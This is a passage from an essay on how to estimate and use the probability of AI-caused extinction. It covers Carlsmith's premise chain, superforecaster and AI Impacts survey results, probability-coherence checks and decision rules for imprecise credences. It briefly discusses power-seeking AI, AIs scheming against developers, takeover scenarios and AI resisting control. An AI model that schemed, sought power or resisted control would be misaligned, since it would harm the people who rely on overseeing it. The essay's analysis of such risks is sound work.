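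How the steps are combined can matter more than any of the estimates. Suppose there are four safeguards, each with an independent 80% chance of working. If any one of them is enough to prevent disaster, all four have to fail, and the risk is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If humanity needs all four, the chance of survival is 0.8⁴, or 41%, and the risk is 59%. Two people who agree on the estimate for every safeguard can therefore give answers that differ by a factor of more than 350 if they disagree about how many safeguards are needed.

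Real safeguards fall somewhere between these extremes. A company's tests, its monitoring and its ability to shut a system down can sometimes make up for each other's failures. But if the only people who can order a shutdown rely on the tests to decide when one is necessary, they won't order one when the tests miss a problem.

Counting routes to disaster can overstate the risk, which *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes as the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. Someone who lists ten routes and gives each a 10% chance might add them up and conclude that disaster is certain. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 65%. If all ten depend on the same failure and happen only together, it is 10%. A motivated pessimist can raise the estimate by adding more routes, just as a motivated sceptic can lower it by adding more steps.

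### The defence of explicit steps

Carlsmith anticipated most of these criticisms. He replied that evidence of bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and that some outcomes require many things to happen. A forecaster who estimates the total directly can forget this, because it is easy to miss how many steps a single vivid story contains. To check whether the number of premises was affecting his estimate, he rewrote the argument with three and got 65% × 35% × 20%, or about 4.6%. This is close to his original answer, but it is only weak evidence that the number of premises didn't matter, because he already knew that answer and had tried to keep the versions consistent.

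A better test is to ask people to estimate both the individual steps and the total. The forecasting company Good Judgment did this with superforecasters, and Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). Their median answers for the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%. Their median answer for the total was 1%, five times as high.

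Medians can produce such a gap, which looks like the multiple-stage fallacy, even if every forecaster is consistent. Suppose there are two steps and three forecasters. One gives 90% and 20%, another gives 20% and 90%, and the third gives 20% for both. Their totals are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. The median for each step is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. The fivefold gap in the survey may therefore come partly or entirely from the way the company combined the answers.

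The separate answers are still useful because they show where forecasters disagree. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1% and Carlsmith's was 5%, but they gave higher probabilities than he did for the first three premises, so their lower total doesn't come from expecting slower progress or thinking safe systems would be easier to build. They disagreed with him about what happens next, particularly whether a trillion dollars of damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power, where they said 5% and he said 40%.

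The superforecasters gave the last premise 40%, while Carlsmith gave it 95%. This is a different kind of disagreement because, as Carlsmith points out, whether such a loss of power would be an existential catastrophe is largely a question of ethics. Skill at forecasting therefore gives the superforecasters little special authority on it. A reader can substitute their own value for that premise and keep the other five, which they couldn't do if they had only a single total.

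### Putting a range on each step

Someone who is very unsure about a step may not want to give it a single probability. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* instead uses a range of answers for each step. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about a version of Carlsmith's premises adapted to assume that AGI is invented. The average answers to the six questions were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%.

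Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each picked a random respondent's answer to each question and multiplied the six answers together. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates reported a best estimate of 1.6%, using the geometric mean, an average based on multiplying values instead of adding them.

A smaller example shows why this figure is so far below 18.7%. Suppose there are two steps, and for each one half the answers are 10% and half are 90%. The average answer is 50%, and 50% × 50% is 25%. Picking the answers at random gives four equally likely results:

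- 10% × 10% = 1%
- 10% × 90% = 9%
- 90% × 10% = 9%
- 90% × 90% = 81%

The mean of these results is still 25%, because when the answers are picked independently, the average product equals the product of the averages. But the median and the geometric mean are both 9%, because one low answer is enough to make the product low. The relative difference between the mean and the median grows with more steps. For six steps of this kind, the mean is about 1.6% and the median is about 0.07%.

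So Bates didn't discover a lower probability of catastrophe. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the risk is zero and a 50% chance that it is 20%. Their probability of catastrophe is 10%, the ordinary mean. Someone who considers all of Bates's simulated risks equally likely to be right should also use the ordinary mean, which is close to 18.7%.

Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no sign of aliens, and it suits that question better. If there is a 50% chance of ten billion alien civilisations and a 50% chance of none, the mean is five billion, but seeing none would be no surprise. The mean number of civilisations is therefore a poor guide to whether any exist, whereas in Bates's case the mean is already the probability of the event in question.

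The spread still suggests that many combinations of the respondents' answers imply a small risk and a few imply an enormous one, so finding out which answers are right could change an estimate greatly. In the simulations, answers about whether people could contain a misbehaving AI accounted for much of the difference between low-risk and high-risk results.

Bates concedes that the method is brittle if the factors are correlated. Picking each answer from a different person breaks any connection between the answers, so a simulation may combine one person's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about containment. This seems to matter for the answers from Carlsmith and nine of his reviewers, who gave a probability for each of the six premises. Averaging the ten answers for each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6%. Multiplying each person's six answers and then averaging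 the ten products gives 10.6%. The second figure is higher because people who were pessimistic about one premise tended to be pessimistic about others.

### Separating the catastrophe from the permanent loss

A forecaster can avoid treating one chain as the only route to disaster by adding a branch for everything outside it. Sienicki and Sienicki do this for three permanent outcomes: human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. Let E mean that at least one of them happens, and let C be a specified catastrophe caused by AI that affects all of civilisation. Let Q be the probability of avoiding all three outcomes given the catastrophe. Then:

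P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

The first term covers futures with both the catastrophe and a permanent loss. The second covers permanent losses without the catastrophe, such as the gradual disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Suppose the catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening and humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding a permanent loss if it does. The chance of a permanent loss through the catastrophe is then 2%. If there is also a 5% chance of a permanent loss without the catastrophe, the total is 7%, and a forecaster who considered only the catastrophe would miss most of the risk. Carlsmith's chain similarly omits other routes to a permanent loss, because his fourth premise requires a trillion dollars of damage from AI systems that seek power.

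The formula doesn't assume that the catastrophe, the recovery and the other routes are independent. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against calculating Q, the chance of avoiding all three outcomes after the catastrophe, by multiplying the chances of avoiding each one. If each chance is 90%, multiplying gives 73%. But Q is 90% if all three outcomes occur in the same 10% of futures, and 70% if no two ever occur together.

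They give no estimates of their own, so a forecaster who wants a number still has to supply every term. But the structure can prevent a misreading of Q. Suppose better safeguards reduce the chance of the catastrophe from 20% to 5%, mostly by preventing the milder cases that people would have recovered from. The remaining cases are worse on average, so Q might fall from 90% to 70%. Humanity's prospects after a catastrophe would then look much worse, even though the first term would have fallen from 2% to 1.5%.

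## Do the estimates people give obey the rules of probability?

An event can't be more probable than a broader event that contains it. Extinction caused by AI is one kind of human extinction, so anyone who puts the first at 10% has to put the second at 10% or more. If N is the narrower event and B the broader one, B can happen with N or without it:

P(B) = P(N) + P(B and not N)

The last term can't be negative, so P(B) is at least as high as P(N). Likewise, P(B | A) is at least as high as P(N | A), as long as A is the same condition in both.

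If a forecast of extinction comes true, nobody will be left to score it, but anyone can check today whether two of a person's forecasts break this rule. If they do, that person has to change at least one of them, whatever happens later.

People break the rule most easily when the narrower event makes a better story. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be broken off. The second group's estimates were on average about three times as high, even though the event they were judging includes a break in relations.

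### Loss of control in the AI Impacts surveys

Something similar happened when AI Impacts asked AI researchers about extinction. It has surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 researchers took part in the third round. Many of them answered one of three questions, assigned at random. Every version asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the cause and the deadline varied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the results:

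| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | none | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

People can't lose control of future AI systems unless AI advances, so the event in the second row is part of the event in the first. The first also includes extinction while people stay in control, which could happen if someone used an obedient AI to design a biological weapon. Yet the median for the second row is twice as high. The 2022 survey had the same two medians, with about 150 people answering each question.

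No researcher contradicted themselves, because nobody answered both questions. Each was assigned a question at random, so the group asked about control is unlikely to have been more worried to begin with. Given how widely the answers varied, a gap as large as the one between 16.2% and 19.4% would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Uneven drop-out could still have made the groups different, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that few people gave up partway through.

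If every researcher's answers to the two questions would have obeyed the rule, the narrower question could not have had a higher mean or median in the whole population. So some researchers would probably have given a higher number if they had been asked the narrower question instead. The data don't identify them, and there may not be many. If 8% of researchers would have raised their answer by 40 percentage points and the rest would have kept theirs, the mean would have risen by 3.2 points, which is the gap in the survey. (The 8% and the 40 points are invented, like the figures in the examples below.) Someone who saw both questions side by side might have noticed the problem and corrected it.

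The medians make the effect look larger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. Depending on how AI Impacts asked about outcomes this bad, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave them at least a 10% chance. The median for loss of control therefore only just reached 10%.

Some respondents may also have answered a different question from the one asked. Suppose people lose control of AI in 200 of 1,000 futures, 40 of those 200 end in extinction, and misuse of AI causes extinction in 20 others. The probability of extinction from AI is then 6%, the probability of extinction from loss of control is 4%, and the probability of extinction *given* loss of control is 20%. A hurried reader could take "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as something to assume and answer 20%, which is higher than 6% but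 doesn't violate the rules of probability.

The mean estimate with a 100-year deadline is lower than the mean without one, as the rule requires, but the difference is so small that it could be due to chance. The researchers may have expected almost all the danger to come within a century, though the sceptics in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* expected most of it after 2100. Or the researchers may have paid little attention to the deadline because they were thinking about whether AI is dangerous at all.

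### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the survey, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at such venues.

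The median answer to the broad question was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. For all three wordings together, the mean was 18.2%, and 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, so the median had again only just reached 10%. The doubling of the median therefore exaggerates how much researchers' opinions changed.

The reversal may have shrunk or disappeared in the new survey. In 2023 the other two wordings together averaged 16.9%, above the broad question's 16.2%. In the new survey they must have averaged slightly less than the broad question, because the overall mean was below the broad question's 18.3%. But the average for loss of control could still be high if a low average for the next 100 years offset it.

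In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives the survey's quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. This disagreement is a different problem from incoherence, because the rules of probability apply to one person's opinions at one time.

For the same reason, people can change their minds without becoming incoherent. Neel Nanda's answers to Carlsmith's six premises multiplied to 9%, for a catastrophe that some humans might survive. Smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports a later interview in which he put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. A reader could reasonably ask how the two estimates fit together if he had held both on the same day, but he gave them years apart, and the difference may only show that he had learned something.

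### When will machines be able to do everything?

The clearest violation in these surveys concerns dates. AI Impacts asks some researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when every occupation will be fully automatable. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation of occupations therefore can't become possible later than high-level machine intelligence. Its probability by any given date should be at least as high, and should reach 50% no later.

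| Survey | Every task, 50% date | Every occupation, 50% date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey (352 respondents), calls the two questions "logically similar". According to Portfolio, AI Impacts still isn't sure why the answers differ so much. Some respondents may have thought about when employers would replace their staff, although "automatable" refers to what machines could do. Others may have pictured particular jobs, such as surgeon or judge, that the word "task" didn't bring to mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects and the selection of respondents among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

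This matters for P(extinction | self-modifying AI) whenever the question has a deadline. If the deadline is 2100, someone who expects the AI in 2042 allows 58 years for a disaster, while someone who expects it in 2098 allows two.

### A tournament with prizes

A survey takes minutes and usually pays nothing for a careful answer. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful forecasts with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, 2023). The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers offered rewards for accurate short-term forecasts and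 for persuasive explanations. For distant events they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for accurately predicting other forecasters' estimates.

A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The table gives the median probabilities for 2100. The experts in the AI rows are AI specialists.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
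|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

These medians obey the rule. Extinction is less probable than catastrophe in every case, and AI alone is less probable than all causes together. But medians can obey the rule even if some individual forecasters break it. Suppose three forecasters give the narrower event 1%, 2% and 9%, and give the broader one 10%, 3% and 4% in the same order. The medians, 2% and 4%, obey the rule, but the third forecaster's estimates of 9% and 4% break it.

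Few participants changed their minds, which is some evidence that they had real opinions, since people making up numbers should have been easier to persuade. But the reward for predicting other people's answers may have kept some participants close to their own group.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published by the institute in 2025, compared the short-term forecasts with actual outcomes. AI had advanced faster than either group expected. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Across all the questions that had resolved, neither group was clearly more accurate. People with high estimates of extinction risk were not clearly better or worse forecasters than people with low ones. The superforecasters' estimates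 were largely coherent, but their olympiad estimate was still far too low, so coherence does not guarantee accuracy.

### Percentages or odds?

The form of the answer had the largest effect. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, has described an experiment in which some members of the public gave the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, while others gave it as odds, "1 in X", after seeing examples of very unlikely events.

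| Median answer | As a percentage | As odds, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The new format reduced the first estimate by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. Both columns still obey the rule, since extinction from AI is less probable than extinction from any cause in each. A researcher who tested only for coherence would have accepted either set of answers.

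People asked for a percentage may treat 1% as the smallest reasonable answer, even if they think the event is nearly impossible. Odds make smaller numbers easier to express, but a list of rare accidents also suggests that the answer should be close to their odds. The experiment changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed, or which column is closer to what people believed.

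In another survey the answers were higher. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted AI Impacts' broad question and asked the audience of a talk about the dangers of AI to choose a range. Before the talk, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers in 2023. The ranges may have contributed, but the organisers had also changed the wording, and people who go to such a talk are likely to be worried already. Nobody can separate these causes without random assignment.

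Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the criticism that the way AI Impacts asks about extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. AI Impacts replies that it asked each respondent about such outcomes in two ways, using four questions in all, and that the results were similar. This is a good defence against the charge that one loaded phrase produced the numbers, since rewording the question changed the share of people who gave at least 10% by at most 13 percentage points. But all four questions asked for percentages, so we can't tell from them whether asking for odds would have changed the answers.

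### What is the 2026 panel forecasting?

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a panel that regularly asks experts, superforecasters and the public about AI. Some of its figures are conditional, and a reader who misses the condition can see a contradiction that isn't there. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

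The 80% is unconditional, but the dates assume that AGI arrives this century. An expert who held both median opinions would give AGI by 2050 a probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and would reach 50% only at the later date when the conditional probability is 62.5%. AI Impacts' 50% dates are also conditional, because it tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, which excludes futures in which a war or an earlier AI disaster stops the work. The panel's 2050 and AI Impacts' 2042 therefore differ in their conditions as well as in their definitions of advanced AI.

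In spring 2026 the panel also considered a catastrophe in which AI kills at least 10% of the world's population. The question isn't conditional on AGI or self-modifying AI. Its outcome covers extinction but not a future in which humans permanently lose power and nobody dies. AI Impacts' outcome covers that future but not a disaster that kills a billion people and spares civilisation. Since neither event contains the other, the rule doesn't determine which should be more probable.

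### No settled opinion, or the wrong question?

A person who has never thought about extinction may have no settled credence and may invent a number to suit the question. Another may have a settled credence that the question doesn't elicit. Either possibility could explain the results from AI Impacts and the public experiment.

The first explanation fits the public well. If people had firm beliefs about extinction, a change of format would be unlikely to move the median from 5% to 1 in 15 million. Even Carlsmith's estimate varied with his mood, and some specialists say they have no number. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk between 60% and 80%, others called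 it low, and a third group thought too little was known to make any estimate. A survey that accepts only numbers either leaves out this third group or makes its members guess.

Other evidence suggests that experts hold stable opinions that a single number describes badly. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about 10% of those contacted. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements and found two clusters of beliefs. People in the first cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the second saw future AI as an agent that might resist control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

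Opinions that people made up on the spot would be unlikely to fit together this well. The clusters may also explain why experts disagree about the probability, since someone who thinks an off switch will always work has little reason to fear losing control. But Field measured agreement on a five-point scale, so his results can't show whether anyone had a stable probability. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, and most came from one fellowship programme.

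Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety were less worried. This doesn't show that learning about the subject makes people worry, because worried people have more reason to study it. Field's own figures for one concept break the containment rule. Field's summary gives the share of respondents who had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea about power that Thorstad criticised, as only 21%. But in the detailed results, 63% had never heard of it or had *only* heard of it. The other 37% knew at least a little about it, so at least 37% must have heard of it.

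Some of Field's respondents also held two views that are consistent, though they may seem contradictory. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% agreed with both. Someone who thinks the risk is 2% and often hears that it is 50% could sensibly hold both views.

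A researcher could separate the two explanations by asking the same people again. If respondents answer the same question a month later and give roughly the same number, they probably have a stable credence. If they then see the broad and narrow questions together and lower the narrow answer, the original wording probably caused the inconsistency. If their answers change with each format and they don't prefer one answer over the others, they may not have a single credence.

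Many experts may be somewhere in between, with what philosophers call an imprecise credence, a degree of belief that covers a range. Suppose a researcher thinks the risk of extinction from AI is anywhere from 2% to 15%, and that loss of control accounts for four fifths of the risk wherever it falls in that range. The range for loss of control is then 1.6% to 12%. Every probability in the first range is higher than the matching one in the second, so the researcher's beliefs obey the rule. But the researcher might think of software updates when asked about "AI advances" and answer 5%, then think of a takeover when asked about losing control and answer 10%.

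## Can such a number guide decisions?

Someone who can only say that the risk of extinction is between 2% and 15% may still know enough to choose between two policies. They need to know how much each policy would change the risk, and how large the risk must be for that change to outweigh the policy's downsides. The exact risk matters only if that threshold lies between 2% and 15%.

### The threshold

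Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and cuts the risk of extinction by a quarter, and extinction would cost 100 units. (These figures are invented, like those in the examples below.) If the risk is r, doing nothing has an expected cost of 100r. The measure lowers the risk to 0.75r, so the expected cost with it is 1 + 75r. The measure pays if:

1 + 75r < 100r

This is true whenever r is above 1/25, or 4%. A person who puts the risk anywhere from 5% to 50% should therefore adopt the measure, and a better estimate wouldn't change that. A range of 1% to 20% doesn't settle the decision, because the measure saves only 0.25 units at 1% but 5 units at 20%.

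The same range can be good enough for one decision and too wide for another. If the measure cost 5 units, the threshold would be 20%, and a range of 5% to 50% would no longer settle whether to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that these estimates are too unreliable for policy is therefore much stronger for some policies than others.

Uncertainty about how much the measure would reduce the risk can matter as much as uncertainty about the risk itself. If the reduction could be anywhere from 5% to 25%, the threshold for paying for the measure could be anywhere from 20% down to 4%. A government that knew the risk was exactly 10% still wouldn't know whether to pay, so it would do better to study the measure than to commission another survey about extinction.

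The threshold also depends on how bad extinction would be, and falls to 0.04% if the loss is 10,000 units instead of 100. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a planner who weighs the wealth that advanced AI could bring against the danger of extinction. It finds that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large spending on safety, and that the planner may prefer not to develop the AI if the risk can't be brought down to zero. This can change if well-being can rise with wealth without limit, because the gains might then outweigh the danger. Even then, the planner would spend a great deal to reduce the risk. Estimates are still needed when the stakes are very high. With a threshold of 0.04%, a forecaster has to know whether the risk is closer to 0.01% or 0.1%, and such small probabilities are very hard to judge.

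Whether r should be conditional on the AI depends on when the government has to pay. If it pays only after somebody has built the AI, it should use P(E | A). If it has to pay in advance, it should use P(E and A), because the money is wasted if nobody builds the AI. If P(E | A) is 10% and P(A) is 30%, then P(E and A) is 3%, so the measure is worth buying once the AI exists but not before.

### Deciding with a range

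The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) represents an imprecise credence as a set of probability functions and compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. A person's imprecise credence in E given A is the set of values these functions give for P(E | A).

If the risk is 1% to 20% without the measure, it is 0.75% to 15% with it. These ranges overlap, but every function in the set gives a lower risk with the measure than without it.

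Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares several rules for choosing when the functions disagree. One of them, Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), ranks options by their lowest expected value under any function in the set. Another, maximality, excludes an option only if some alternative has a higher expected value under every function. The table gives the expected values in the example.

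| Risk | Do nothing | Pay for the measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1 | −1.75 |
| 4% | −4 | −4 |
| 20% | −20 | −16 |

For the range of 1% to 20%, the worst value is −20 for doing nothing and −16 for the measure, so Γ-maximin selects the measure. Maximality permits either choice, because doing nothing is better at 1% and worse at 20%. If the range is 5% to 50%, both rules select the measure.

The main objection to Γ-maximin is that it bases the decision on only the most pessimistic probability function. Someone whose range is 0.001% to 5% would have to pay for the measure, even though it isn't worth the price over most of that range. The decision can also depend on exactly where they put the upper end, which may be the part of the range they are least sure about.

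Maximality has the opposite fault, because it often gives no advice. It would still permit doing nothing if the range were 1% to 99%. Halving the price of the measure wouldn't change this, since the threshold would fall only to 2%. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, an online discussion, presents maximality as a natural extension of choosing the highest expected value. Defenders of maximality can reply that a person with such weak evidence has no good reason to prefer either option, and that a rule shouldn't recommend one without such a reason.

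Maximality can even permit an option that is never the best. Suppose a half-measure costs 0.6 units and cuts the risk by an eighth. It is better than doing nothing only if the risk is above 4.8%, and better than the full measure only if the risk is below 3.2%. At any given risk, at least one of the other two options is therefore better than the half-measure. But neither is better across the whole range of 1% to 20%, so maximality permits the half-measure. Levi's stricter rule excludes it because that rule permits only options that are best under at least one function.

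A person can't escape these problems by claiming to know nothing. If their probability for a theory ranges from 0% to 100%, ordinary evidence won't narrow that range, according to the encyclopedia, because a probability function that starts near either extreme can stay there. Bradley, who defends imprecise probabilities in a thesis on scientific uncertainty, concludes that making decisions with so little knowledge is "inevitably difficult".

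### Elga's argument for precise credences

The philosopher Adam Elga thinks the trouble is in the imprecise credences themselves. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone who puts the chance of rain tomorrow between 10% and 80%. They care only about money, and they know that they will be offered two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
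- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Accepting both bets guarantees a profit of $5, so refusing both makes no sense. Anyone with a precise probability will accept at least one, since A is attractive if the chance of rain is below 60% and B is attractive if it is above 40%. But if someone's probability ranges from 10% to 80%, maximality permits them to refuse each bet when it is offered. Γ-maximin requires them to refuse each if they consider the bets separately, because the worst expected values are −$5 for A and −$7.50 for B.

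A government could make the same mistake about AI. It might refuse to fund a safety programme because AI may be harmless, and then refuse to invest in AI because it may be dangerous, even if doing both would have left the country better off whether AI turned out to be harmless or dangerous.

Elga considers several repairs and rejects them all. A person could bet according to the midpoint of their range, 45%. But if the evidence doesn't support an exact probability of rain, it would be strange for it to support an exact price of $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. Or refusing A could narrow their range to between 60% and 80%, so that they then accept B, but they would be changing their mind about the weather without learning anything about it. They could also refuse A while planning to accept B. Elga replies that B has the same payoffs whether or not someone offered them A earlier,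 so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

According to the encyclopedia, Jake Chandler, as well as Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, pointed out that one kind of rule for imprecise credences does forbid refusing both bets, and Elga has acknowledged this. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences of decisions are too strong. They defend rules that permit refusing both bets, and note that the rule Elga overlooked gives odd results in other problems. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's objection fails if an imprecise credence is a kind of vagueness.

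A person using Γ-maximin can also avoid the loss by considering both bets together. Accepting both guarantees $5, which is better than the worst expected value of any other plan. They will also want to keep to this plan after accepting A, because refusing B would then leave them with a worst expected value of −$5, while accepting it would still guarantee $5. So although the example is a good reason to look ahead, it isn't a convincing reason to give up imprecise credences.

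Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't determine which precise number to choose. He allows that two rational people might have different precise probabilities given the same evidence. Someone who narrowed 1% to 20% down to 3% would refuse the safety measure, and someone who narrowed it to 5% would buy it. Grilo (2026), in a post also called *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, agrees with Elga and so isn't worried by an argument that we have no impartial reason to prefer any action over another. A precise credence lets a person choose, but it may be no better supported than the other numbers in the range.

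### Should people stop asking for p(doom)?

*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces Yudkowsky's reasons for disliking the habit of exchanging these numbers. He thinks any probability of doom should be conditional on what people do, and that people with the same number may have "wildly different models". He also complains that most people have never practised giving probabilities, and that the number has become a sort of astrological sign. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

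His point about models matters for decisions. Suppose two people both put the risk at 20%. One thinks the measure from the earlier example would cut it by a quarter, while the other thinks only a worldwide ban would reduce it at all. The first should pay 1 unit to save 5, and the second should keep the money. They would quickly discover this disagreement by discussing policies, but not by comparing their risk estimates.

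Several commenters on Yudkowsky's proposal thought the new question was also unclear. One asked whose policy he meant, since a United Nations treaty is very different from a rule from American regulators. Another compared the question to asking someone in 1875 or 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next 50 years. A third pointed out that every policy leaves some chance of extinction, and asked whether 50%, 10% or 1% would count as preventing it. Anyone who answers the question therefore still needs a probability, because they have to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

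In another reply, a commenter said that people who work on preventing an AI takeover need rough probabilities to plan their work. The commenter described constantly thinking about the risk given particular developments, such as AIs scheming against their developers, or a responsible company having a three-year lead. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AIs scheme, and that the chance of a takeover is 50% if they do and 5% if they don't. A project that halves the risk from scheming AIs lowers the total by 5 percentage points. One that removes all the risk from AIs that don't scheme lowers it by 4. If the chance of scheming were 10% instead, the reductions would be 2.5 and 4.5 points, and the second project would be better.

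This is a convincing defence of conditional probabilities, but not of a single p(doom). It also fits Yudkowsky's demand that the numbers depend on what people do. The post that reproduces his thread recommends giving ranges, and separating the risk from building superintelligence soon with present techniques from the overall risk. One commenter worried that listeners would confuse the two estimates, and that the first might greatly overstate the danger because developers will be using different techniques by then.

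King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, wants people to drop the term entirely. He lists some of the things it can mean:

- AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years.
- AI kills everyone within 80 to 200 years.
- Everyone dies shortly after AGI arrives, given that it arrives.
- Everyone dies shortly after superintelligence arrives, given that it arrives.

He says there are about ten more. People who mean different things may also be arguing about different factual questions, such as whether language models can become AGI or whether superintelligence will be hard to align with human interests.

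One commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* imagines a conversation between Alice, who gives a p(doom) of 90%, and Bob, who gives 5%. Alice is talking about disempowerment and Bob about extinction. Bob thinks disempowerment is 95% likely but is willing to accept it in order to build AI. He and Alice disagree about whether disempowerment is acceptable, but someone comparing their numbers might conclude that they disagree about what will happen.

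Alice and Bob could solve this by saying which outcome they mean, and King himself recommends describing the event exactly when talking to someone who understands probability. His list is a good argument against undefined numbers, but a speaker can answer it by defining p(doom) first. King also objects that many people find explicit probabilities strange and dismiss the whole subject when they hear them, and defining the number doesn't fix this. For a general audience he prefers plain statements such as "It's risky." That may persuade people better, but a government still has to decide how much to spend.

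### Kruel's question, rewritten

Kruel's question can be rewritten so that the answers would help someone choose between policies. One version is:

> Suppose you learn that, by the end of 2050, an AI has designed and trained a successor without human help, and that the successor did better than the original on a set of AI research tasks published on 1 January 2027. A panel named on the same day has confirmed this. A random draw then decides whether a law will require every such AI to pass independent safety tests before anyone uses it outside its laboratory. What is your probability that fewer than 5,000 members of *Homo sapiens* will be alive at some time in the 100 years after the panel's announcement, whatever the cause, (a) if there is such a law, and (b) if there is not?

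| Part | Kruel's later version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | AI "capable of self-modification" and "not provably non-dangerous" | An AI has trained a better successor without human help |
| Outcome | Human extinction as a result of AI | Fewer than 5,000 humans, from any cause |
| Dates | Within 100 years, with no starting point | AI by the end of 2050, then 100 years from the announcement |
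| Policy | Not stated | With or without a testing law |
| "Given" | Not stated | You learn about the AI, and a random draw sets the policy |

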